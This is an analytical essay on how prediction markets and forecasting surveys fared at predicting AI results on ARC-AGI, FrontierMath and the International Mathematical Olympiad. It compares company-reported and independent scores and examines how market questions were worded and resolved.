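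Forecasters did less well at predicting who would win. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), 23 forecasters gave OpenAI 29%, Google 17% and four other named AI companies a combined 27%. "Another organization", the correct answer, got 28%. OpenAI was unlikely to win because the contest bars internet access and pays only for published solutions. But forecasters were told to look for the result on ARC Prize's general leaderboard, which also includes commercial models, so some of the 29% may have come from people who thought they were forecasting the best model in the world.

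### After 2025

Unrestricted models soon scored far higher than the contest entries. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026, according to Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Traders in that market gave an 18% chance to a score above 90% before April. The market's creator allowed general-purpose software around the model, such as a coding assistant, but ruled out anything built specifically for ARC, which would probably have excluded a system like Poetiq's. By July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the highest score before 2027 was 96.5%.

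The grand prize has raised another wording problem. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45% in a copy from June 2026. The 2025 version of the market required a score of 85% on the private set, but if ARC Prize changed that threshold, the market would instead depend on whether ARC Prize paid the prize or made a binding promise to pay it. ARC Prize has since announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that 2026 is the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest and that the grand prize will go to the top score. If the newer market has the same clauses, traders would have grounds to argue for a Yes even if the winning team scored well below 85%.

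## FrontierMath: forecasts too low before o3 and too high after it

FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3. The best models had solved about 2% of the problems, and forecasters had almost no history to extrapolate from. The AI Digest survey had been open for three weeks by then and included a question about the best FrontierMath score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025.

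The median forecast was 40%, very close to the final result of 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's review of the survey. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 132 valid intervals, 101 (76.5%) contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. On the survey's other four benchmarks, the median was almost exact for machine-learning research (a forecast of 1.1 against a result of 1.13 on RE-Bench) and too high for software engineering (88% against 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified). It was too low for computer use (60% against 72.6% on OSWorld) and cybersecurity (62% against 82% on Cybench).

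### Two medians behind the 40%

The FrontierMath median combines two groups of forecasters. Those who responded before o3 expected a score of roughly 10%, and those who responded after it expected roughly 50%. Epoch's review puts the earlier group's median "around 30%" below the result and the later group's around 10% above it. The first figure could mean 30 percentage points, which gives a median of about 11%, or 30% of the result, which gives about 28%. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a progress report from May 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), says that o3's score, which it lists as 24%, had already exceeded the earlier group's median for the end of 2025. A median of 28% would not fit that, so Epoch must mean percentage points.

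The combined figure is therefore accurate mostly by luck. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 scored respondents from before o3 and 275 from after it. If the 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question split in the same proportion, about 118 were early and 235 late. If all the early respondents answered below 40%, about 58 of the later ones, or a quarter, must have done the same for 40% to be the overall median. The median would have been lower with more early respondents and higher with fewer. If the survey had closed on 19 December, its forecast would have missed by as much as the MATH forecasts of 2021.

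The early respondents were not sceptics about AI. AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. One early respondent, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, registered her answers on 13 December 2024, a week before o3. When she later scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

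So general caution about benchmarks can't explain her miss on FrontierMath. The benchmark's low starting score may well explain it, and may also explain the misses in the 2021 MATH forecasts. A forecast of 10% already meant fivefold growth in about a year, which would be bold on most tests, but the score grew twelvefold within weeks.

### The platforms after o3

AI Digest also put its questions on Metaculus and Manifold, where people could keep updating their forecasts. Manifold's traders bet on ranges of scores, the highest of which was 30% to 100%. After o3, they gave that range an 89% probability, which left little to forecast. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* is therefore labelled "old buckets" on Manifold and links to a replacement with narrower ranges for high scores. Manifold said it preferred to rebuild markets when AI exceeded expectations,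 because starting with twenty ranges would have spread trading too thinly.

Manifold closed the cash version of the replacement market on 12 February 2025, when it shut down its sweepstakes. A copy on Manifold shows final prices of 38% for a score of 65% or more, 21% for 50% to 65%, and 12% for 40% to 45%, the range that contained the result. If traders spread their expectations evenly within each range, the median was about 56%. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a higher median, 65.7%, at about the same time. The middle half of its distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%, well above the result. Both groups were small, with 14 traders on Manifold and 15 forecasters on Metaculus, but their forecasts were further above the result than those of the later survey respondents.

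| Approximate date | Forecasters | Median forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November to 20 December 2024 | Survey respondents before o3 | about 10% |
| 20 December 2024 to 20 January 2025 | Survey respondents after o3 | about 50% |
| February 2025 | Manifold, cash version | about 56% |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | 65.7% |
| Late October 2025 | Manifold, play-money version | below 35% |
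| | Result | 40.7% |

By the autumn, the forecasts were too low again. In late October, the 113 traders in a play-money copy of the market on Manifold put 57% on a score below 35% and 9% on the correct range. They had reason to doubt a higher score, because only two months remained and the best single run Epoch had seen was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that figure, but also that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. One trader took this to mean that 70% was arguably within reach of a single model. Another answered that 70% was Epoch's upper bound and that 57% was the real figure. A third, who had been selling No shares, admitted to having only "a vague intuition" that OpenAI would release something strong before the end of the year.

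A separate market, Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, appears to show much higher expectations. Its page gave an "expected" score of 55.1% in July. In early December, a copy on Manifold showed 47.2%. These numbers are easy to misread, because the market had only four ranges and Manifold had to turn their prices into one score. The published figures fit a simple formula that places every score in the middle of its range and treats the lowest range as 25% to 40%, since o3 had already reached 25%. For the July prices, the formula gives

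0.27 × 32.5 + 0.56 × 57 + 0.13 × 82.5 + 0.04 × 95 = 55.2,

almost exactly the number on the page. The largest term comes from the range between 40% and 74%, which the formula counts as 57% even if everyone expects 41%.

The December prices show how misleading the "expected" score can be. In early December, traders put 45% on a score below 40%. About a week later they put 1% on it and 98% on the range from 40% to 74%, so a score above 40% had presumably appeared in between. The "expected" score on Manifold rose to 57.2%, more than 16 points above the survey's final figure, even though traders were nearly certain of the correct range. July's 55% shouldn't count as a 14-point error either, because traders then gave a 27% chance to a score below 40% and a 56% chance to the correct range.

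The Metaculus forecast also fell over the year. A later copy of the question on Metaculus, with 22 forecasters, shows 42.4%, less than two percentage points above the result. The copy is undated, so the forecast may already reflect the December score.

### Which score counts

OpenAI reported 25.2% for o3, but the survey listed 24%. The difference stems from a survey rule that excluded any system whose computing cost more than the wages of a person who did equally well. OpenAI had shown two scores, about 8% and about 25%, without saying what either had cost, so Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, estimated the costs in the comments on Manifold's first market.

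He began by guessing that o3 needed $20 per problem to score 8% and $10,000 per problem to score 25%. For people, he guessed $200 (about four hours of a graduate student's time) and $1,000 (about three days). By these guesses, o3 was cheaper than people at 8% but more expensive at 25%. With cost on a logarithmic scale, the lines for o3 and people cross at about 16%, which became his first estimate of the score that should count. He then decided he had probably misread an Epoch employee's remark about the costs and cut his guesses for o3 to $7 and $1,200, which moved the crossing point to 24%. Another trader had guessed that only the lower bar in OpenAI's chart should count, which would have put the score between 5% and 10%. The survey page marked the 24% as unconfirmed but still showed it to later respondents as the starting point.

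The gap between company scores and independent ones became much wider with o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released at the end of January 2025. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could run Python code. Epoch got 11% with the same model, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computation or a different set of the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later said that OpenAI's runs had far more reasoning time than the public could get.

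OpenAI's 32% settled both of Manifold's markets on a score above 30%. *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* accepted any credible report about any fully automated method, and it resolved Yes on 31 January. *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* resolved Yes on 20 February, after traders in the comments had pointed to the same result. If the rules had required Epoch's own measurements, both markets would still have resolved Yes by the end of 2025, but most of a year later than they did. Epoch's best run was still at 29% in October. These two markets are therefore safe to use for scoring probabilities but not for judging how early the milestone came.

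In the replacement market, traders argued at length about whether the 32% should count. One considered company scores worthless, because companies have an incentive to inflate them and Epoch's figure was less than half as high. Another was about 95% sure that the score was real. This trader argued that a system that makes many attempts and compares them, without seeing the right answer, is a legitimate AI system, even if the model inside it would score much lower on a single attempt. The play-money version of the old market had already resolved to "30% to 100%" because of the 32% score. The trader who defended the score conceded that Manifold would probably have to reopen that market if AI Digest rejected the number.

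OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025 did not settle the model's FrontierMath score. Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* depended on the score OpenAI would publish with the release, but OpenAI published none. A commenter reported that Epoch had measured about 10%. The market's creator waited two weeks, as the rules required, and then resolved it to "less than 30%". Epoch's review gives 18.7% as the highest score in its own runs of o3. Reported scores for o3 therefore range from about 10% to 25.2%, depending on the version, the test setup and who judged the results.

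OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions, which added to the distrust. The public learned of the funding only on the day OpenAI announced o3, so it can't have influenced the early forecasts. Afterwards, anyone who suspected OpenAI had trained on the problems had a reason to expect a lower final score, because the survey's rules allowed its organisers to adjust or disqualify contaminated results.

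There is little sign that such suspicions moved prices, though. In the October argument, the sceptical trader did mention companies reverse-engineering private test sets. The other trader replied that this would raise a model's score in Epoch's runs as well as in the company's own. The reply is sound, at least for problems OpenAI had seen, so OpenAI's access can't explain why it measured 32% for o3-mini and Epoch only 11%.

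### Did forecasters overreact to o3?

Epoch's review concludes that forecasters, including the reviewer, read too much into o3. The reviewer wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and still thinks a 75% forecast would have been reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level, half were graduate level and a quarter were research level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate problems would score around 75%.

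The review identifies two mistakes in this reasoning. The levels were a poor guide to which problems a model can solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The jump from 2% to about 25%, so soon after the benchmark appeared, was also given too much weight. The reviewer notes as a smaller complication that the 25% came from OpenAI and the final 40.7% from Epoch, whose scores are often lower.

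The rest of the survey gives some support to the idea of an overreaction. The o3 announcement sharply raised the best reported score on two of the five benchmarks, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified score rose from 55% to 71.7%, and that was the only benchmark on which the overall median forecast was too high. On RE-Bench, Cybench and OSWorld, where o3 changed the starting score little or not at all, forecasts were accurate or too low.

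But inflated starting scores would explain these facts equally well. In both cases the new starting score was a company's figure, obtained under generous conditions. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept the 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, because o3 had five attempts at each task and the survey allowed only one. Respondents who judged the pace of progress correctly would still have forecast too high a score if they added the expected gain to an inflated starting score.

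After o3, the median respondent expected the FrontierMath score to rise from 24% to about 50%, a gain of about 26 points. On Epoch's own runs, it rose from 18.7% for o3 to 40.7%, a gain of 22 points. The expected gain was only about four points too large, and the higher starting score accounts for the rest of the roughly ten-point overshoot.

The Metaculus forecasters in February did even better on the same check. They had seen OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini, so their median of 65.7% implied a gain of about 34 points. Epoch's scores rose by about 30 points, from 11% for o3-mini to 40.7%. Manifold's traders, at about 56%, expected a gain of only 24 points.

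The change from one measurement to another doesn't fully excuse the forecasters. Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI released in April, and nobody knows what it would have measured for the December version. Gains in points are also a crude measure of progress, since the last problems on a test are usually the hardest. And people who read the rules could have asked whose score would decide the question, although the rules named AI Digest as the judge without specifying whether it would follow OpenAI or Epoch. Still, the change in measurement explains about half of the survey's overshoot and possibly most of the overshoot on the platforms, so overreaction to o3 was only part of the cause.

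Errors in the benchmark are another reason the highest forecasts failed, and Epoch's reviewer could not have known how many there were. In early 2025, a Manifold trader estimated that about 10% of the problems were faulty, including errors Epoch had not yet found. The actual share was 42%, and Epoch AI's June 2026 revision corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five more. If every error had made the computer reject a correct solution, no system could have scored above about 58% on the original test without cheating. Some errors were surely harmless, so the true limit was higher, but a quarter of the Metaculus distribution lay above 78.5%, a score that may have been impossible for any model. The errors would have lowered o3's score too, so they explain the failure of the very high forecasts better than they explain the size of the gain during 2025.

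### Forecasts of 80% and above

The boldest forecasts for 2025 were in Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, which had 115 traders. In early 2025, some of them placed large orders against each other at prices between 35% and 40%. The main optimist was encouraged by a Polymarket market on a score of 90%, reasoning that 80% must be much easier if a tenth of the problems were faulty. The opponent said betting against the Polymarket version would be "free money". The 80% market resolved No, as did Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which had 293 forecasters.

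Some forecasters on that Metaculus question may have relied on the wrong score. The question's page lists a recent result of 49% among the reasons for a higher forecast. That appears to be the score a trader quoted on Manifold for an OpenAI agent, which needed 16 tries at the problems to reach it. The survey's rules did not allow a grader to pick the best of several attempts.

Traders moved much less on longer deadlines. At the end of November 2024, a copy on Manifold showed a 31% chance of a score above 85% before 2027. The price was 29% a few days before o3, according to Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, which then had 49 traders. A later copy on Manifold, with 84 traders and a storage date around September 2025, shows 33%. The price may have risen and fallen again in between, but whatever o3 had added was nearly gone by then. With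 an extra year, the chance was 58% in July 2025, according to Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*

The 33% chance turned out to be low, though it seemed sensible when Epoch's best run was still below 30%. When Cotra reviewed her record at the start of 2026, she expected a score of about 80% by the end of that year. By June, that event was trading at 99% in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, and Claude Fable 5 has since scored 87%. The optimists in the 80% market lost their bets on 2025 because they were months too early.

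## Forecasts of an olympiad gold from 2022 to January 2025

FrontierMath was weeks old when o3 arrived, but people had been forecasting an olympiad gold for almost four years before an AI achieved it. The best-known forecasts came from a November 2021 argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. They looked for a near-term event on which they clearly disagreed, and the olympiad was the only one they found.

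### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his own probability of an AI winning gold at under 8% and Yudkowsky's at over 16%. The win could come at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, but the AI had to exist before the contest and work within the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky had worded his forecast more loosely, giving 16% to the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, because he disliked the IMO Grand Challenge's requirement that developers publish their system beforehand. A model finished in October 2025 that solved that July's problems might meet Yudkowsky's terms but not Christiano's.

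Christiano gave an AI gold an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so neither expected one. Christiano measured the stakes in bits, where one bit means that one forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, while Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if none did, because he gave that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%. Even a full bit is modest evidence about whose views to trust, and Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question. Still, he expected a gold to change his own views, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI (AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's) by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

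In 2025 Christiano explained on Manifold how he had arrived at 8%. His snap judgement was that a gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he raised his estimate only after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. He thought he had made the common mistake of overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well (he had been at the 2008 olympiad). Yudkowsky had also picked the claim of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, which made it more likely to be wrong. Christiano then kept his final estimate lower because he wanted to stay consistent with his first answer.

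But Christiano didn't attribute the miss mainly to these biases. Public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, and an 8% forecast already implies that a gold would require progress about that fast.

He had mostly been worried about automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs in a formal language. He thought one might solve the two easiest problems, as well as geometry and a few standard types of algebra and number theory problems. That would be enough for gold in the 10 to 20% of years when the cutoff was 28 points or lower. He considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which ask about counting or arranging objects and often need an idea specific to the problem.

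For this reason he separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

One commenter, a former olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest in Romania, thought a gold was much more likely than Christiano's two numbers implied. In 2015, for example, the five easiest problems were two geometry problems, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation to solve in whole numbers and an equation whose unknown is a function. A program with a special method for each type might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest one.

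The commenter was right about the gap between the two events. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted instead, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025 OpenAI's and Google's models scored 35 points but missed problem 6, which was combinatorics. None of these systems achieved the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance, but the 2025 models achieved the one to which he had given 8%.

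### The first prices on Manifold

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, created a market on the bet as soon as Christiano published it. He announced the market in the comments under the post, where another user soon reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. The lower price was still far above the forecasts of both parties to the bet. One commenter estimated 30%, citing only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought.

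The early price is weak evidence of what traders believed. When the price was 40%, a No share sold for 0.60. To someone who agreed with Christiano that a gold had an 8% chance, that share was worth 0.92 on average, a gain of 53%. But the money would be tied up for nearly four years, which reduced the gain to about 12% a year, and an active trader could hope for more in markets that ended sooner. The user who had pushed the price down complained about this. Chen agreed that it was a weakness of long markets and suggested remedies such as interest-free loans to traders.

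### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants worked through four stages, discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for persuasive written reasons. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

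Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
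| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad gold was the biggest surprise for both groups. The experts' 8.6% nearly matched Christiano's figure, so his forecast was ordinary for an informed person in 2022, and Yudkowsky's was high.

Both tournament figures are less exact than they look. Few AI specialists took part, and on the two other AI questions for which Hadshar gives numbers, only five specialists answered one and nine the other. The olympiad question asked for a year, so the institute presumably derived the probabilities from the forecasters' distributions. On the tournament's question about advanced AI, forecasters gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If they did the same here, 2.3% is below the lowest percentile that a typical superforecaster gave.

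Both groups were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so their low numbers here did not come from a general pessimism about technology. For carbon dioxide removed by these machines, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

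A better explanation is that expecting little change usually works. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. But expecting little change works badly when test scores are about to rise from almost nothing, as they did on MATH after 2021 and on FrontierMath with o3. As late as 2023, no AI system could earn a single olympiad point, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025).

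In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy made a bolder forecast, that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. He extrapolated from chess, where computers had overtaken people in the 1990s, and Go, where they had done so in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians took this for a joke because the trend had only two data points.

### AlphaProof's near miss

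By the spring of 2024, part of Christiano's scenario had come true. A commenter on his post pointed to a new system that solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for the average gold medallist, and thought Yudkowsky was on track to win. But usually only one or two of an olympiad's six problems are geometry.

The price on Chen's market changed most in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points, one short of gold. It rose in two jumps that month, by about 50 percentage points in total. Traders put the price at about 70% in September, so it had probably been near 20% before the news. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, at first attributed the rise to "Strawberry", the code name of OpenAI's o1, but then noticed that the dates didn't fit. He wrote in *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) that people seemed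 "genuinely surprised" by DeepMind's result.

DeepMind's score may have justified a 50-point change in the forecast. The system missed gold by one point, which mattered little because four complete solutions are enough for gold in some years. It therefore had a fair chance of gold on an easier paper even without improvement, and its developers had a year to improve it.

Speed was a more serious obstacle. The system had needed days for some problems, and even a perfect score at that pace would not have met Christiano's terms. He allowed people to translate the problems into a formal language, as DeepMind's experts had done, but he gave no partial credit and did not let a company make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

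Manifold traders who discussed what could still go wrong named the time limit, an unlucky choice of problems, and the cost, which might keep DeepMind from entering its system. A price of 70% left a 30% chance of failure for any reason. That price looks reasonable, perhaps even bold, because only one more contest would count.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 should have been important news for this market. One trader bought 1,000 mana of Yes shares and wrote that a model could apparently do contest mathematics without special training if it had more time for hard problems. Another replied that time was exactly what kept the price at 70%.

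The notes on Manifold's price chart link a jump to the silver-medal news but none to o1. Large standing orders may have hidden part of the reaction. Around this time, a trader offered to buy 10,000 mana of No shares at 72%, and an equally large order for Yes at 70% followed in October or later. If both orders were open at once, two people were largely keeping the price between 70% and 72%.

Some traders still doubted that language models could reason. In October one of them linked to a study by Apple researchers, who had altered the problems in a school arithmetic test and concluded that language models only match patterns. Another trader replied that the winning system would probably not be "just an LLM" and pointed to AlphaProof. Both underrated language models, since OpenAI and Google reached gold scores in 2025 with reasoning models that wrote their proofs in English.

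The price rose again after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. By early January it had reached 85%, a jump that one trader called "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago". The table compares Chen's market with Manifold's smaller market, which covered only the 2025 olympiad.

| Approximate date | Chen's market | 2025 olympiad only |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 58%, then 40% | |
| Early July 2024 | about 20% (inferred) | |
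| September 2024 | about 70% | 65% |
| October 2024 | 70% or more | |
| Early January 2025 | 85% | 77% |
| Later in January 2025 | 82% | |

### Was 85% too high?

Traders on Manifold argued about the higher price through January. One bought No shares, reasoning that AlphaProof had caused the original jump and there had been no news of it since July. To this trader, it made little sense for the price to rise so much because of o3. Others found the lack of news unremarkable, because Google rarely releases a second version within half a year and the next olympiad was the natural time to show one.

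The main argument for the higher price was that o3 had opened a second route. If AlphaProof came to nothing, OpenAI's next model might still win. Simple arithmetic shows how much this argument had to carry. Suppose the 70% from the autumn covered every route except OpenAI's reasoning models. To raise the total to 85%, those models needed an even chance of gold in the cases where everything else failed:

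70% + 30% × 50% = 85%.

OpenAI's results for o3 on FrontierMath showed that it could find correct final answers, but the olympiad awards points for proofs, and traders pointed out that o1 and o3 had trouble writing rigorous ones. A little later, someone on Manifold asked what the case for No still was. A sceptic listed combinatorics, the time limit and the possibility that AlphaProof had been lucky to get a functional equation as problem 6. The sceptic also cited o3-mini's poor olympiad results, and so had more hope for AlphaProof than for OpenAI's models. Another trader objected that o3-mini was a small model and that OpenAI would use far more computation in a serious attempt.

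The optimists better predicted what the companies would do. One trader called a gold "overdetermined" and expected a couple of laboratories to win one that year. This trader thought that DeepMind's strength in geometry would make up for the reasoning models' weakness there, and that the prestige would attract a serious effort. Two companies announced golds in July, although neither used a separate geometry system. The sceptics were right that combinatorics was the weak point, but solving five of the six problems was enough for gold.

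Some of the doubt was about how the market would be resolved. A trader on Manifold repeatedly considered betting on Chen's market but decided against it. Solutions to olympiad problems appear online within about a day, so any model trained later in 2025 would have them in its training data. The outcome could then depend on whether Christiano or Yudkowsky considered a test fair, and the trader thought nobody could be more than 80% sure of that. The trader preferred the market on the 2025 olympiad, which stood at 77%.

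The looser terms could also push the price up, because they gave the market more ways to resolve Yes. In January a note on the chart linked a seven-point rise to a comment proposing to test o3-mini on the 2024 problems. One trader who insisted that such a test could not count bought 10,000 mana of No shares. Christiano ruled out the old problems in a reply on Manifold, and OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of the month. Chen's market was still at 82% after both events, so hopes of an early win on old problems probably explain little of the price.

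### A gold by a publicly available model

Metaculus forecasters were more cautious, though they were forecasting a harder event. In a December 2024 copy of the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, the combined median of 15 forecasters was November 2025. They gave a 50% chance to the middle range of June 2025 to August 2026, and a 7.1% chance to a date after January 2030. In October, Metaculus users had forecast July 2026 for an open-source model, eight months later than the median for a publicly available one.

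Spreading the probability evenly between the quartiles gives about 30% for a gold by July 2025 and about 55% by the end of the year. Manifold's market on the 2025 olympiad stood at 77% within weeks of that copy, but its rules did not require the model to be publicly available. A November median makes little sense for a contest held in July, unless forecasters expected companies to release a capable model months later and test it on that summer's problems.

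The requirement mattered because the OpenAI model that won gold in July 2025 was experimental and unreleased. Metaculus users may have been allowing for a delay before release. By about July 2025, their estimate for a publicly available model had moved back to 10 January 2026, according to a list beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

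## The olympiad price in 2025, and how the contracts were settled

At the start of 2025, Manifold's traders thought an AI would probably win gold that year, but by the time contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July, the traders thought it probably wouldn't. The drop in price is easiest to follow in the smaller of the two main markets, which covered only the 2025 olympiad.

| Approximate date | Price | Traders |
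|---|---|---|
| End of January | 77% | 52 |
| April | 69% | 142 |
| Late May | 51% | 206 |
| Early July | 44% | 294 |
| 9 July | 38% | 318 |

Austin Chen's larger market started higher and fell just as far. In February, one trader was still willing to pay up to 91% for Yes shares, according to a comment page on Manifold. Around 12 July, the price was 45%.

The last price before OpenAI's announcement on 19 July is less certain, because it comes from people's memories. One trader wrote afterwards that the odds had been 50% a week earlier and had dropped to about 26% because nobody had heard of a company trying. A commenter in the discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) remembered a price of "like 40%". They may have been looking at different markets. The commenter probably meant Chen's, since a reply recalled that the same market had once stood at about 85%. The 26% figure is the more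 specific recollection, but until someone checks the list of bets, it remains possible that the price in Chen's market was well above that.

### Rising scores and a falling price

The most obvious bad news for the optimists came in March, when researchers tested leading language models on the problems of the US olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the international olympiad and helps to select the American team. The models scored under 5%. One trader on Manifold wondered how this fitted with their very high scores elsewhere, and whether they had also seen FrontierMath's problems in training. Another explained that companies had mostly trained reasoning models on problems with short answers, so the models had learned to take shortcuts. An olympiad marker would reject a shortcut that could earn the point on FrontierMath.

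Scores improved quickly after that. On 2 April, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on the same problems. A sceptic pointed out that the problems had been public for two weeks by then, hinting that the model might have seen them. In May, Google announced a score of 49% for Deep Think, an unreleased mode of the model that explores several lines of reasoning at once.

The price fell instead, by 8 points between January and April, a period that includes the result under 5%. Weak test results may explain that drop, but they can't explain the further 18-point fall between April and late May, when the best reported score was doubling.

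Traders who sold in June and early July gave various reasons in the comments on Manifold. One suspected that people proposing problems would try them on a language model first and change them until it failed. Others replied that the jury chooses problems to test students and has no reason to think about AI. Someone else had asked o3 a simple question about circles several times and always got the same wrong answer. Another trader bought 500 mana of No shares after hearing the mathematician Terence Tao on a podcast, because the trader took his remarks to mean that no AI could finish within the time limit and thought Tao might have inside information.

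The worry about time was reasonable, since Google's AlphaProof had needed up to three days for some problems in 2024. The other reasons were weak, and nobody in this group wrote that the companies might not take part.

### Was a score of 30% close to a gold?

The trader who lost confidence in the ARC-AGI-2 bet had first applied the same theory to the olympiad, arguing that models already scoring 30% would soon reach 80%. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned five of the seven points on one problem, the trader reasoned, people should have expected a model that earned at least five on all six, for a total of at least 30 out of 42. On this view, traders had failed to understand how AI improves.

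However, a model with 30 points would have missed gold in 2025, when the cutoff was 35. Paul Christiano, one of the two judges of Chen's market, also gave no credit for partial solutions, so a model that earned five points on every problem would have counted as solving none of them.

The trader made an exception for tests with several levels of difficulty, such as FrontierMath, but didn't think the olympiad was one. Yet each day of the olympiad usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. According to the essay that Epoch AI published before the 2025 contest, most contestants in 2024 solved the two easy problems, about a third solved each medium one, and very few solved either hard one. On the USAMO, the best public models could solve the first problem of each day and almost nothing else. A score around 30% therefore meant that models could solve the easy problems, which is weak evidence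 about whether they could solve the hard ones.

MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, gave the 2025 olympiad problems to publicly available models just after the exam, too late for the results to affect most of the price history. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with about 31%, and Grok 4 scored 11.9%. Even these scores came from a generous test, in which each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and chose the best through a knockout tournament that it judged itself.

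Still, the theory predicted the direction of progress better than the market did. OpenAI and Google scored 83% with unreleased models on problems where the best public model had just scored 31%. Companies' unreleased models are usually some months ahead of their public ones, and a forecaster who looked only at public models would have missed this lead. The theory is less reliable on timing, and similar reasoning led many forecasters to expect too high a FrontierMath score for the end of 2025.

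Others who called the price too low had the same difficulty with timing. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, had bet in 2023 that an AI gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely, and he said after the announcement that the olympiad markets had been "incredibly underpriced". But a 70% chance by 2027 is consistent with a 40% chance for 2025. In the discussion of OpenAI's result, one commenter called the gold obvious to "anyone paying attention". Another objected that expecting a gold eventually is different from expecting it on that date, from that company.

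### Would a company enter, and report the result?

The trader who remembered the fall to 26% had a different explanation, writing that much of the remaining probability had been on the case in which "no one bothers". A company might have a system good enough for gold but never run it on the problems, or it might run the system and not publish a bad result. In either case, the market would resolve No.

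Traders had good reasons to take this possibility seriously. Google had published very little about AlphaProof since its silver-medal score in July 2024. In its essay, Epoch called this surprising, because Google had announced no AlphaProof results on the USAMO or the Putnam (the main American contest for university students), both of which had taken place since then. Epoch suggested that Google might have stopped investing in the system or found further progress too expensive. In the spring, a trader on Manifold had already said that the two biggest uncertainties were whether the laboratories would be willing to invest in this test and whether the organisers would choose problems that are hard for AI.

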